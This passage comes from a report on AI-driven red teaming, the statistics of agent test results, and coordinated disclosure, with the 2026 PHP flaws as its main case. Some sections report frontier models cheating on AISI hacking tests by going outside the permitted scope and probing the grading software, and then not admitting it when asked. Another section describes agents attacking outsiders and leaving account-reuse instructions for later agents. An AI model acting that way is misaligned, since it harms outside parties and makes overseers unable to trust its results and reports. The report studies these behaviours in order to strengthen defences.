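Automatic isolation also disconnects machines that no intruder has reached. Suppose the hospital's alert fires 20 times a week and only one alert a year is caused by a real intruder. Isolating a machine after every alert would disconnect about 1,040 machines a year, all but one of them needlessly. If each false alarm took half an hour of somebody's work, the total would be about 520 hours a year. The hospital might accept this for office laptops, since an extortion attack could stop most of its work for weeks, but it could not accept the risk of disconnecting a machine that controls patients' medication.

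A stricter rule could wait for a second sign of intrusion, such as an office computer trying to log in to a server it has never used. If that rule fired twice a week and isolated the machine at minute 20, there would be 104 isolations a year instead of 1,040. The hospital would avoid nine-tenths of the disruption, and its margin would shrink by five minutes, to 20. That margin assumes attackers need 40 minutes. Incalmo's fastest successful attack took 12 minutes, though on a small network without defenders, and neither rule would act in time against an attacker that fast.

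The response can also vary with the machine. The hospital might disconnect laptops automatically, but on a clinical server it might suspend only the suspicious account and phone the person on duty. It should limit how many machines the system can isolate at once, or an attacker could deliberately set off alarms to make the hospital shut itself down. Before letting the system disconnect anything, the hospital can run it for a month just to record which machines it would have disconnected.

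Repeated tests may lead analysts to assume that any odd alert comes from the red team's agent. The red team can vary the timing of its tests and make sure that one or two people who know about each test can see every alert. Analysts should treat each alert as real until one of those people has matched it to the agent's log, in case a real intruder is active at the same time.

### The tests that regulators require

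CBEST has applied this kind of secrecy since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test. An accredited outside company studies who might attack the firm and writes realistic scenarios. The testers carry these out and assess how well the firm detects and responds to them. Regulators choose most of the firms, but a firm can volunteer, and an incident can prompt a test.

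The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires similar threat-led tests every three years, and the European Central Bank (ECB) has a guide to carrying them out, TIBER-EU. Under its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the ECB selects banks for these tests mainly by their importance to the financial system and can change the interval. The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks, according to *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*. Afterwards they must work through the attack with the defenders, an exercise known as purple teaming.

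The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) says that firms need not test more often because the tests are costly and take many resources. With twelve weeks of testing every three years, testers are active about 8% of the time. Preparation is also slow. The National Law Review notes that a firm has up to six months after notification to submit its detailed scope, and a new open-weight model could catch up with the frontier in that time.

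An industry commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and wants firms to supplement them with their own automated testing. Cheap agent runs lower the cost of doing so, though people still have to supervise the agents and fix the flaws they find.

Human-led tests look for weaknesses that most agent exercises leave out. The most common scenarios in the 2025 CBEST tests involved compromised suppliers, deceived employees and malicious insiders. An agent could write a convincing email, but an organisation has good reason to forbid it from contacting staff unsupervised. Experienced testers can phone a helpdesk and stop if they notice an employee becoming distressed. They can also spend weeks moving slowly to avoid detection, which agents have so far done badly. Because CBEST uses outside companies under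 a regulator's supervision, a firm can't quietly choose an easy test for itself.

A bank could combine the two by running nightly checks and new-model tests with its agent all year. A few times a year, a person could direct the agent against the live network without telling the defenders. The test held every three years would continue, but the bank would already have fixed the weaknesses its agent could find, so the testers could use their 12 weeks to look for harder ones.

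The bank should then use the results of the human-led test to change the agent's work. Suppose the testers trick the helpdesk into resetting a password and then cross from a development network into the live one. The bank can close the connection between the networks and add it to the nightly checks, while people keep testing the helpdesk with occasional calls. If the agent missed that connection for months, the bank should find out why and correct the harness. It can also use the miss to help estimate how many other flaws the agent has not found.

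## Judging what a test result shows

If the hospital's agent reaches the fake patient record in one run out of ten, that proves there is a weakness, because a real attacker who fails nine times can try again. If all ten runs fail, the hospital has learned much less. There may be no route to the records, or the agent may have missed one through bad luck, poor tools or lack of skill.

Even a successful attack needs checking. The Linux kernel's guide to reporting flaws, *Security bugs*, requires a reproducer, which is a way for developers to trigger the problem themselves. An issue that nobody can reproduce doesn't count as a security bug. This rule helps overloaded developers sort reports, but the hospital shouldn't dismiss an attack on its network because one repeat failed. Some attacks depend on timing and work only occasionally, so the team should repeat the attack several times from the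 same starting point.

### What ten failures rule out

Let *p* be the chance that a single run succeeds. If the runs are independent, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)^10. The highest success rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)^10 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26*

If the true success rate were above 26%, there would be a less than 5% chance of all ten runs failing, so 26% is called the 95% upper limit. The hospital therefore can't rule out an attack that works one time in four. An attack that works less often is even easier to miss. If the true rate were 5%, there would be a 60% chance of all ten runs failing, and an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 40% chance of getting in.

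| Runs, all of them failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For about 30 runs or more, the limit is close to three divided by the number of runs. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range costs $168, so 300 runs at that price would cost about $50,000.

Claude Mythos 5's 12 failures on that range put an upper limit of 22% on its success rate, but the limit applies only to the model, harness, budget and system in the test. GPT-6 Astra got into the same network in every run it finished.

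The runs must also be independent, and agents can undermine this. During the July incident in which its agents attacked outsiders, AISI found that one agent had left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and that later agents had followed them. Each run should start from a fresh copy and share no storage or accounts with the others. Runs can also fail for the same reason. If a firewall blocks the agent's scanner every time, ten failures are hardly more informative than one.

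### Estimating what nobody has found

When a test does find flaws, the next thing to ask is how many it missed. Two testers who search the same system separately can estimate this from their overlap. Suppose one finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second tester found 12 of the first tester's 30, or 40%. If the second tester finds 40% of all flaws, then its 24 findings are 40% of the total, and the total is 60:

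*estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60*

Together the testers know of 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 flaws, so an estimated 18 remain. Ecologists count animals the same way, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that one tester finding a flaw doesn't make the other more likely to find it. That assumption fails when some flaws are easy for both testers and others are hard for both. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides data to check it. The researchers gave agents 265 real code changes from programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL, each containing a known vulnerability. An agent got credit only if another AI model judged that the agent had explained the cause of the flaw.

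OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 202 of the flaws and the older GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 208. Since the two models found 206 between them, a team that trusted the formula would think only two flaws remained, when the true number was 59.

Different models can miss the same flaws, which limits the benefit of using more of them. Yang and colleagues tested eight models from five companies, and all eight missed the same 23 flaws. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, the expected number would have been less than one. Those flaws may be unusually hard to find, or the models may have learned from similar data. Errors by the judging model could also account for some of the 23.

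Developers see the same overlap in practice. According to the Linux kernel documentation, bugs found with AI "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, blamed "enormous duplication" on people using the same tools, as TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports. If several models find a flaw easily, an attacker will probably find it early too, so defenders should give it high priority for repair.

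The estimate can also be too high. If one tester examines only web servers and the other only staff passwords, their findings will overlap little or not at all. If there is no overlap, the formula divides by zero.

A reader cannot tell from the estimate alone that it is wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used a version of the method to estimate how many actions were missing from an agent's logs. In one set of simulations, he made records a fifth more likely to disappear if they described actions that one of the logs could not record. The method's 95% range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before.

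If the hospital uses two similar models, it should therefore treat the estimate of 18 unfound flaws as a minimum. It will get a better estimate, and probably find more flaws, by pairing unlike testers, such as an AI agent with a person or with a conventional code scanner, which searches for patterns that its makers have defined. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), by the security company Snyk, compared AI agents with a scanner. Claude Opus 4.6 found all the flaws on Snyk's list that let an attacker run database commands, but none of those that involved sending data over insecure connections. This shows that a model can miss whole categories of flaw that a scanner catches. The comparison can't show which tool is better, because Snyk sells the scanner and used its findings as the list.

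### When the test causes the failure

A token limit that is too low can make a capable attacker look weak. Under the limit AISI sets for its short exercises, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A red team can check for this problem by plotting the agent's progress against tokens used. If the agent is still making progress when it reaches the limit, the limit is too low.

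The harness can lower a score just as much. Peng and colleagues ran six hacking frameworks without their knowledge bases, the reference material provided for the agents to consult. Three scored significantly higher, one rising from 42 to 57, because material that didn't fit the target had been misleading the agents.

Harnesses built for security work aren't reliably better than ordinary ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 sol found 126 flaws with OpenAI's security harness and 148 with an ordinary coding harness, mostly because the model reported nothing more often when it used the security harness. Anthropic's security harness raised the share of flaws that Claude Opus 5.5 found by 7.7 percentage points, at about ten times the typical cost. A team should try at least two harnesses before drawing strong conclusions from a failure.

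Refusals should be counted separately from failed attacks. If the model refuses in four of ten runs and fails in the other six, the hospital has only six failed attacks to count, and the upper limit on the attack success rate rises from 26% to 39%. Counting the refusals as failures would credit the hospital for the model developer's safeguards, which a criminal with an open-weight model may not face.

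An attack can have a different result on a test copy than on the live system. It may fail on the copy because the copy lacks a forgotten server that would have let the agent in, or succeed because somebody switched off a protection to make the copy work. For each successful route, the team should check, as harmlessly as possible, whether every step is also possible on the live system.

Planting a few weaknesses of varying difficulty helps catch many of these problems. If the agent misses an open file full of passwords, something is wrong with the test, and the agent's failure to reach the patient records means little. Finding every planted weakness is only mildly reassuring, because people tend to plant the kinds of flaw they already know about.

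### Successes that broke the rules

An agent can also succeed by cheating. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models try to cheat without being prompted to. The models had to hack a simulated system to find a hidden piece of text, and each task had rules about which systems and methods were allowed. AISI defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule.

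Each of the five models made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A separate AI model read the full record of each run and marked any attempt to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
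| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures are minimums because the monitoring model may have missed some attempts. They also include failed attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have inflated the models' scores. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. Common methods were searching the internet for the answer, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the testing software for the solution.

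Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they did not always admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little better as evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in question in 87% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40%. AISI has people read the records behind its published capability results, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has affected those results. A red team can do the same with modest effort if it starts with the successful runs.

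How the team then counts the rule-breaking runs can greatly change the result. METR (2026), a research non-profit, tried to measure the length of software task, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

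Suppose the hospital's agent returns the code from the fake record in six of 20 runs, but in two of those six it copied the code from the server that manages the test. Those two runs don't show whether the agent could have got past the hospital's defences without this shortcut, so the hospital should report between four and six successes out of 20. It should then close the shortcut and repeat the two runs.

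Some forbidden routes are real weaknesses. If the agent gets in through the outside laboratory's connection, which the hospital had excluded from the test, it has broken the rules and the hospital must tell the laboratory. But a criminal could use the same route, so the hospital still has to fix the weakness. The report on each run should record separately whether the agent kept to the rules and whether a real attacker could do what it did.

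### Measures of progress

The number of flaws found is easy to count, but it depends heavily on who is looking. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, says in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that reports rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day in early 2026. Most of the recent reports are correct. The increase is probably due to better tools, since the kernel is very unlikely to have become ten times less secure in two years.

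A low count of flaws can also come from bad code. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) found that language models miss a larger share of flaws as the number in a file increases. If managers judge a team by its count, the team also has a reason to report trivial flaws, or to report one flaw as several. The following measures are better evidence of whether an organisation is getting safer.

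**Time to detect** runs from the attacker's first action to the moment a defender recognises it. It should be measured separately from the time to contain the attack. In AISI's July incident, detection took up to three days and containment about an hour, so detection was the part to improve. An average over detected attacks can be misleading. For example, defenders might notice five of ten test attacks, each after ten minutes, and a year later notice the same five just as fast, plus three stealthier ones after two hours each. The average would rise from 10 minutes to 51 although the defenders had improved, so the hospital should always report the share of attacks detected as well.

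**Time to fix** can mislead in a similar way. A team that repairs 50 easy flaws within a week but leaves a serious one open for a year will report an excellent average if it counts only finished repairs. Reporting the age of the oldest serious open flaw prevents this.

**The share of attack routes closed** should be measured against a fixed starting list. If the hospital knew of 20 routes to its records in January and has closed 15 by July, the share is 75%. If a new model finds ten more routes in June, adding them to the list cuts the share to 50%, even though none of the repairs has failed. The hospital should track January's routes and June's separately, and count a route as closed only when the original attack and close variants of it fail.

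**Flaws that return** are easy to count if the team keeps an automatic test for each flaw it repairs. If three of 60 repaired flaws reappear within a year, the hospital should look for a shared cause, such as staff building new servers from a template that still has the old settings.

**Attacker cost** is the average amount an attacker must spend to reach a fixed target once. The idea is older than AI agents. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 computer assurance meeting, describes a Swedish experiment based on the hypothesis that a system is more secure if breaking in takes more effort. Students attacked a real system, and the expected time to a breach was four hours.

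Estimates of what an attack with an AI agent costs have to include failed runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful runs on AISI's simulated small company cost about $42 each, but only three runs in ten succeeded. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success. The cost may be low even when every test run fails. Ten failures at $42 each are compatible with a success rate of 26%, and therefore with a cost of about $160 per success, which would deter hardly anyone.

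### A fixed test beside a moving one

Attacker cost can fall even if the defences stay the same. On AISI's hardest range, the typical successful run cost less than half as much with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra. An organisation that always tests with the newest model can't tell how much of a change comes from its own work, so it also needs a test in which the attacker stays the same. Suppose a bank keeps a copy of its January network and makes 20 runs with each combination of model and network:

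| Successful runs out of 20 | January's network | July's network |
|---|---|---|
| January's best model | 12 | 2 |
| July's best model | 19 | 12 |

The repairs cut the older model's successes from 12 to two. If the bank had used only the newest model each time, it would have seen 12 successes in both January and July, and might have concluded that six months of repairs had achieved nothing. The bank is still in trouble, because attackers can now use better models than January's, and the newest one gets in more than half the time. It should use the fixed test to judge its repairs and the moving test to judge its current danger.

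The fixed test has to keep the same model, harness, budget, starting access and scoring. An open-weight model stored on the bank's own machines is the safest choice. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, notes that developers who built around a single model have already had to cope when it became unavailable.

Every fixed test eventually stops being useful. Once January's model fails in all 20 runs, the test can't measure further improvement in the bank's defences. AISI has the opposite problem with its short exercises, because recent models solve nearly all of them. The bank should introduce a harder test before January's model fails every run, and use both tests for at least one cycle so that it can link their results. It should also hide some of the targets from the staff who make the repairs, because they might otherwise fix only what the test checks.

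## Telling other organisations about a flaw that has no fix yet

A hospital can correct a bad setting in its own network without telling anyone. But if its red team finds a flaw in a program that thousands of other organisations also run, it usually has to wait for the program's makers to write a patch. Until then, all the other organisations are at risk, and the hospital can't safely warn them all because the warning could reach an attacker.

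The usual approach is coordinated disclosure, with an embargo until an agreed date. For a commercial product, the embargo may cover only the finder and the manufacturer. For open-source software, it starts with the maintainers, who may never have received such a report. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) reassures them that "a report is not a breach" and that they have time to check the claim before deciding what to do.

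### How long an embargo lasts

Finders have commonly given vendors ninety days to fix a flaw before making it public. That limit made sense when a finder could assume that nobody else would soon find the same flaw, and that attackers would need days or weeks to turn a published patch into an exploit. AI has weakened both assumptions, and attackers may not need the patch at all. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). He wants open-source projects to patch and release faster.

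OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publishing flaws that it finds in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it reports flaws privately and normally publishes them only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer. It may publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if it can't reach the maintainer or doubts that the maintainer will act, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect people.

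A flexible disclosure date helps a maintainer who is making progress but needs longer, though it puts less pressure on one who is making no progress. In 2026, the maintainers of PHP were recovering from a delay of that kind.

### The PHP flaws

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP, an open-source programming language. The first signs of a serious flaw in it appeared in 2024, while one of its developers was fixing a problem from an outside audit. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that the security team drew up several possible fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The team decided by consensus, and nobody knew of a way to exploit the flaw, so work on it stalled and restarted for months. The foundation,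 which pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure". Because the flaw was discovered inside the project, no outside finder had set a deadline.

On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began testing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August, Calif reported an attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem, which let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz, another security firm, reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. OpenAI credits Wiz with discovering both flaws that PHP eventually fixed.

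Both flaws involved leftover data. PHP limits how much memory each request to a website can use. In the first flaw, if a request reached this limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. In the second, an error at the wrong point could leave PHP referring to memory that had belonged to a previous request. The faulty code handled memory and errors, which matter to nearly every request. The developers had to correct every instance of the mistake, because missing one would have meant another emergency release.

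The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install a packaged version from a distributor such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, so the distributors needed time to build patched packages. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the PHP team also helped adapt the fix for old versions that PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz approached large cloud hosts where the PHP team had no contacts. Cloudflare and other firewall vendors prepared filters to block the attack, which would protect sites that were slow to patch. According to Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, close to 100 vendors eventually worked under the embargo.

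### How the PHP embargo broke down

The team planned to publish on Thursday 22 October. On the Friday before, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes secured builds of open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his company found the flaw for itself that night, using its own tools and a frontier model given a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard received the full details the next day.

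An attacker may also have known about the flaw by then. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt could have followed a leak, or somebody could have found the flaw independently.

The public leak began on Tuesday 20 October at about 15:00 UTC, when the flaws' CVE numbers started circulating online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one person who had posted them on a programmers' forum later apologised and said a contact had told them there was no embargo. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others who were trying to build exploits, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical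 bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, but says it could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

Chainguard published fixed builds at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, more than six hours before the new release time of 14:00. An attacker could compare them with the old builds to find the flaw while users of other distributions still had no patch.

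*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out both sides of the resulting dispute. Lorenc argues that the flaw was easy to find and that much about it was already public. He also argues that several vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in use, which justifies an early release under disclosure guidelines. Adermann replies that "there were no confirmed exploits", only people probing for a way in. Lorenc says he immediately notified the group, while Adermann says nobody communicated with the PHP team. Both statements could be true if Lorenc told only the other vendors.

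Lorenc had good reason to doubt that the flaw would stay secret, because his own company had found it in one night. That was a reason to press the maintainers for an earlier release, but he acted without their agreement. Barnes, who thinks Lorenc was wrong, points out that somebody is always probing, so no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it. Evidence of exploitation can also be false. Volker Dusch, who handled communication for the PHP team, checked several screenshots of supposed exploits and found that the exploits worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP. A group under embargo should therefore agree at the start on what counts as evidence of exploitation, such as a log showing that an attacker's command ran on a real server, and on who will judge it.

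Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that the process was in some ways a model until it broke down "at the moment of truth". Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. But the flaws stayed out of public view for ten weeks, and the PHP team knew of no working public exploit when it released the patch. Without the embargo, the leak would have come before a patch was available.

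### OpenAI's five stages and three tests

On the day of the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a standard five-stage process for handling critical flaws in widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the stages.

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They use frontier models to look for ways around the patch and for similar flaws.
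2. Affected organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example, while a distributor adapts the patch for an older version.
3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP these included the White House, CISA and authorities abroad.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
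5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators to install it.

OpenAI suggests three tests for deciding who gets early notice: whether the organisation protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep a secret. Comparable organisations should face the same tests, and the maintainers make the final decision. Each recipient gets only what its job requires. One may need a working exploit to test a firewall filter, while another needs only the traces an attack would leave in its logs.

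The group would reconsider the date if the flaw leaked, if attackers began exploiting it, if a public code change revealed it, or if slow repairs were putting users at greater risk. The last condition covers cases like the delay after 2024. OpenAI has not settled how long an embargo should last or how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak, and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for advice on both.

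### How many organisations to tell

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of organisations that know. If each of *n* recipients has a chance *p* of leaking, and their leaks are independent, then:

*chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

| Recipients | Each leaks with probability 1% | Each leaks with probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

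With about 100 vendors involved, the PHP team would probably have faced a leak even if each vendor had a 99% chance of keeping the flaw secret. Making each recipient a tenth as likely to leak reduces the overall risk about as much as telling a tenth as many recipients.

Telling fewer organisations also has a drawback, because those left out start preparing only when attackers also know about the flaw. Suppose ten organisations already know of a flaw in a program that runs websites, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it. Telling an eleventh raises the chance of a leak by about 0.9 percentage points. If a leak would expose every website that uses the program for five days, telling the eleventh adds an expected 0.009 × 5 = 0.045 days of exposure per website.

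If the eleventh organisation is a distributor that serves 5% of the websites and needs three days to prepare, early notice saves 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 days per website, over three times the expected loss from a leak. If it is a hosting company that serves 0.1% of them and also needs three days, early notice saves 0.003 days, a fifteenth of that loss. OpenAI's three tests correspond to the share of users the organisation protects, the time it needs, and its chance of leaking.

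Telling a thousand small hosting companies about an unfixed flaw would make a leak nearly certain, even if together they serve most of the web. It is better to tell a firewall vendor that protects many of their customers.

The risk of a leak also depends on when each organisation is told. Suppose that the embargo lasts ten weeks and that each recipient's 1% risk of leaking is spread evenly over them, at about 0.1% a week. If 100 organisations know from the start, the chance of a leak is 63%. If ten know from the start and the other 90 hear only in the last week, it falls to about 17%. This is an argument for telling more organisations late, as in OpenAI's fourth stage. The real benefit is probably smaller, because leaks may become more likely as the release approaches and more staff handle the patch. The PHP leaks, for example, all came in the last week.

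None of those leaks seems malicious. Somebody gave Chainguard a hint, somebody misinformed a forum user, and Calif published its video by mistake. Clear instructions might have prevented some of these leaks. Choosing recipients more carefully could not have kept the flaw from Calif, because Calif had found it.

### When somebody else finds the flaw

An attacker could find the same flaw independently, even if every recipient keeps it secret. Shortening the embargo reduces this risk, but telling fewer organisations does not. If the chance of an attacker finding the flaw is 5% each week, it is 40% over a ten-week embargo and 19% over a four-week one.

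If 100 recipients are told at the start, the two risks together leave a 22% chance that the flaw stays secret for ten weeks. Waiting until the last week to tell 90 of them raises that chance to about 50%.

Nobody knows the true weekly figure. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the PHP flaw within two weeks, which suggests the figure is high, but all three are skilled defenders and two had OpenAI's strongest tools. Criminals with open-weight models are some months behind. Chainguard's discovery is more worrying because it took little effort once the company knew which program to search. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and the only detail Chainguard had was the program's name.

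A group that learns of several independent finders should therefore bring the release forward, even if some distributors aren't ready. But there is a limit to how early it can release. Emily Fox of Red Hat argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process that relies on people and trust. Somebody still has to persuade dozens of competing vendors to finish at the same time, and a rushed patch that breaks websites will discourage their owners from installing the next one.

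### Three clearinghouses

No one could arrange ten weeks of preparation by 100 vendors for every serious flaw. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Most need much less coordination than PHP did, but somebody still has to sort them. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives about 70.

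A clearinghouse collects reports from many finders, checks them, merges duplicates and passes them to the people who can fix the flaws. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) counts at least five private initiatives that started within a two-month period in 2026 to help with open-source repairs. Two of them, Akrites and Athena, are clearinghouses. The US government started a third clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in July.

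| | Gold Eagle | Akrites | Athena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | US Treasury, with CISA and other agencies | Linux Foundation | Chainguard, with about two dozen companies |
| Receives | Reports of flaws found with AI, in software and networks | Flaws in critical open-source software | Findings in open-source software |
| Who sees the reports | Government and industry engineers | A shared response team and the maintainers | Maintainers, in batches |
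| Duplicates | Staff stop teams from looking for or fixing the same flaw | One team contacts maintainers on behalf of many firms | Staff merge them before contacting maintainers |
| Known output | In July, was receiving reports and ranking patches | In June, commitments of staff and money | In June, over 20,000 findings processed and 2,000 patches written |

Gold Eagle grew out of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and works inside VINCE, a platform that CISA already used to receive and coordinate vulnerability reports. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages it, with contributions from the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, companies and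 open-source projects. Officials said at the launch that frontier models such as Mythos would also search for flaws, so Gold Eagle adds its own findings to the reports it receives, which increases the repair work.

Akrites' backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large banks and telecoms companies. They promise to provide engineers or pay for them. Akrites' founding letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, commits them to acting as "maintainer of last resort" when nobody looks after an important program. This could be their most useful promise, because coordinated disclosure fails if nobody is there to receive the report. They also say they will judge success by how widely people install patches.

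Athena has the most detailed record. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that it had written more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects by late June. That is about one patch for every ten findings, and maintainers may not accept them all. Athena also plans to rebuild affected programs as hardened versions before public disclosure. If attackers can get those versions, they can look for the changes, as they could with Chainguard's early PHP builds.

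The shortage of people to fix flaws is a good reason to pool engineers. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of security, says banks have contacted the company because frontier models are finding vulnerabilities that the banks are "not equipped to fix".

### Objections to clearinghouses

A central store of unfixed flaws is an attractive target. If a clearinghouse holds 1,000 flaws and there is a 1% chance each year that an intruder copies them all, the expected loss is ten flaws a year. The expected loss would be the same if 1,000 separate holders each kept one flaw and had the same 1% chance of a break-in. But the sudden release of all 1,000 flaws would overwhelm everyone who writes or installs patches, while ten separate leaks would be manageable.

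Akrites describes an undisclosed flaw in a widely used program as "in effect, a weapon". It also points out in its founding letter that every additional holder of an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely, so a clearinghouse that replaces dozens of separate holders could reduce the risk. This only works if the original finders stop circulating the details themselves. The clearinghouse can also limit the damage from a break-in by storing exploits separately from descriptions of the flaws and deleting exploits once it no longer needs them. Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a way to distribute flaws without leaks when the White House announced the programme, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

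Some organisations may hesitate to give a government details of an unfixed flaw because intelligence agencies use such flaws for spying. The best-known example is EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept for its own use. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and hackers published the exploit in April. Many organisations had still not installed the patch in May, when criminals used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, one of Gold Eagle's contributors. A binding rule that no agency may exploit or hold back a flaw submitted to Gold Eagle would help reassure firms, though outsiders would find it hard to check whether agencies complied.

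Shane Barney, a former head of security at a US immigration agency, told GovCIO that firms have little information about how the law would protect them if they voluntarily disclosed a flaw. He said they may therefore not disclose it, particularly when there is no fix.

Having several clearinghouses may also bring back the duplicate reports they are meant to prevent. Each merges only the reports it receives, so three of them could send the same flaw to one maintainer. Some overlap in membership should help them coordinate, since Chainguard leads Athena and also signed the Akrites letter. But Chainguard's conduct in October shows that a member can sincerely support coordination in general and still act alone under pressure. A simple remedy would be for each open-source project to name one clearinghouse, and for the others to forward it anything they receive about that project. Projects that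 prefer to deal with finders directly could name themselves.

### Flaws that no patch can quickly fix

The PHP team needed ten weeks to write and distribute a patch, but a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and passwords secret, can take years to fix. A patch may be enough if the weakness is in how one program uses a method. If the method itself is weak, experts have to agree on a replacement and build it into browsers, bank cards, phones and industrial equipment, and both ends of each connection have to support it. Even then, an attacker could decrypt messages they had recorded before the change.

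In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used AI to find new cryptographic weaknesses and told the US government about them. The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

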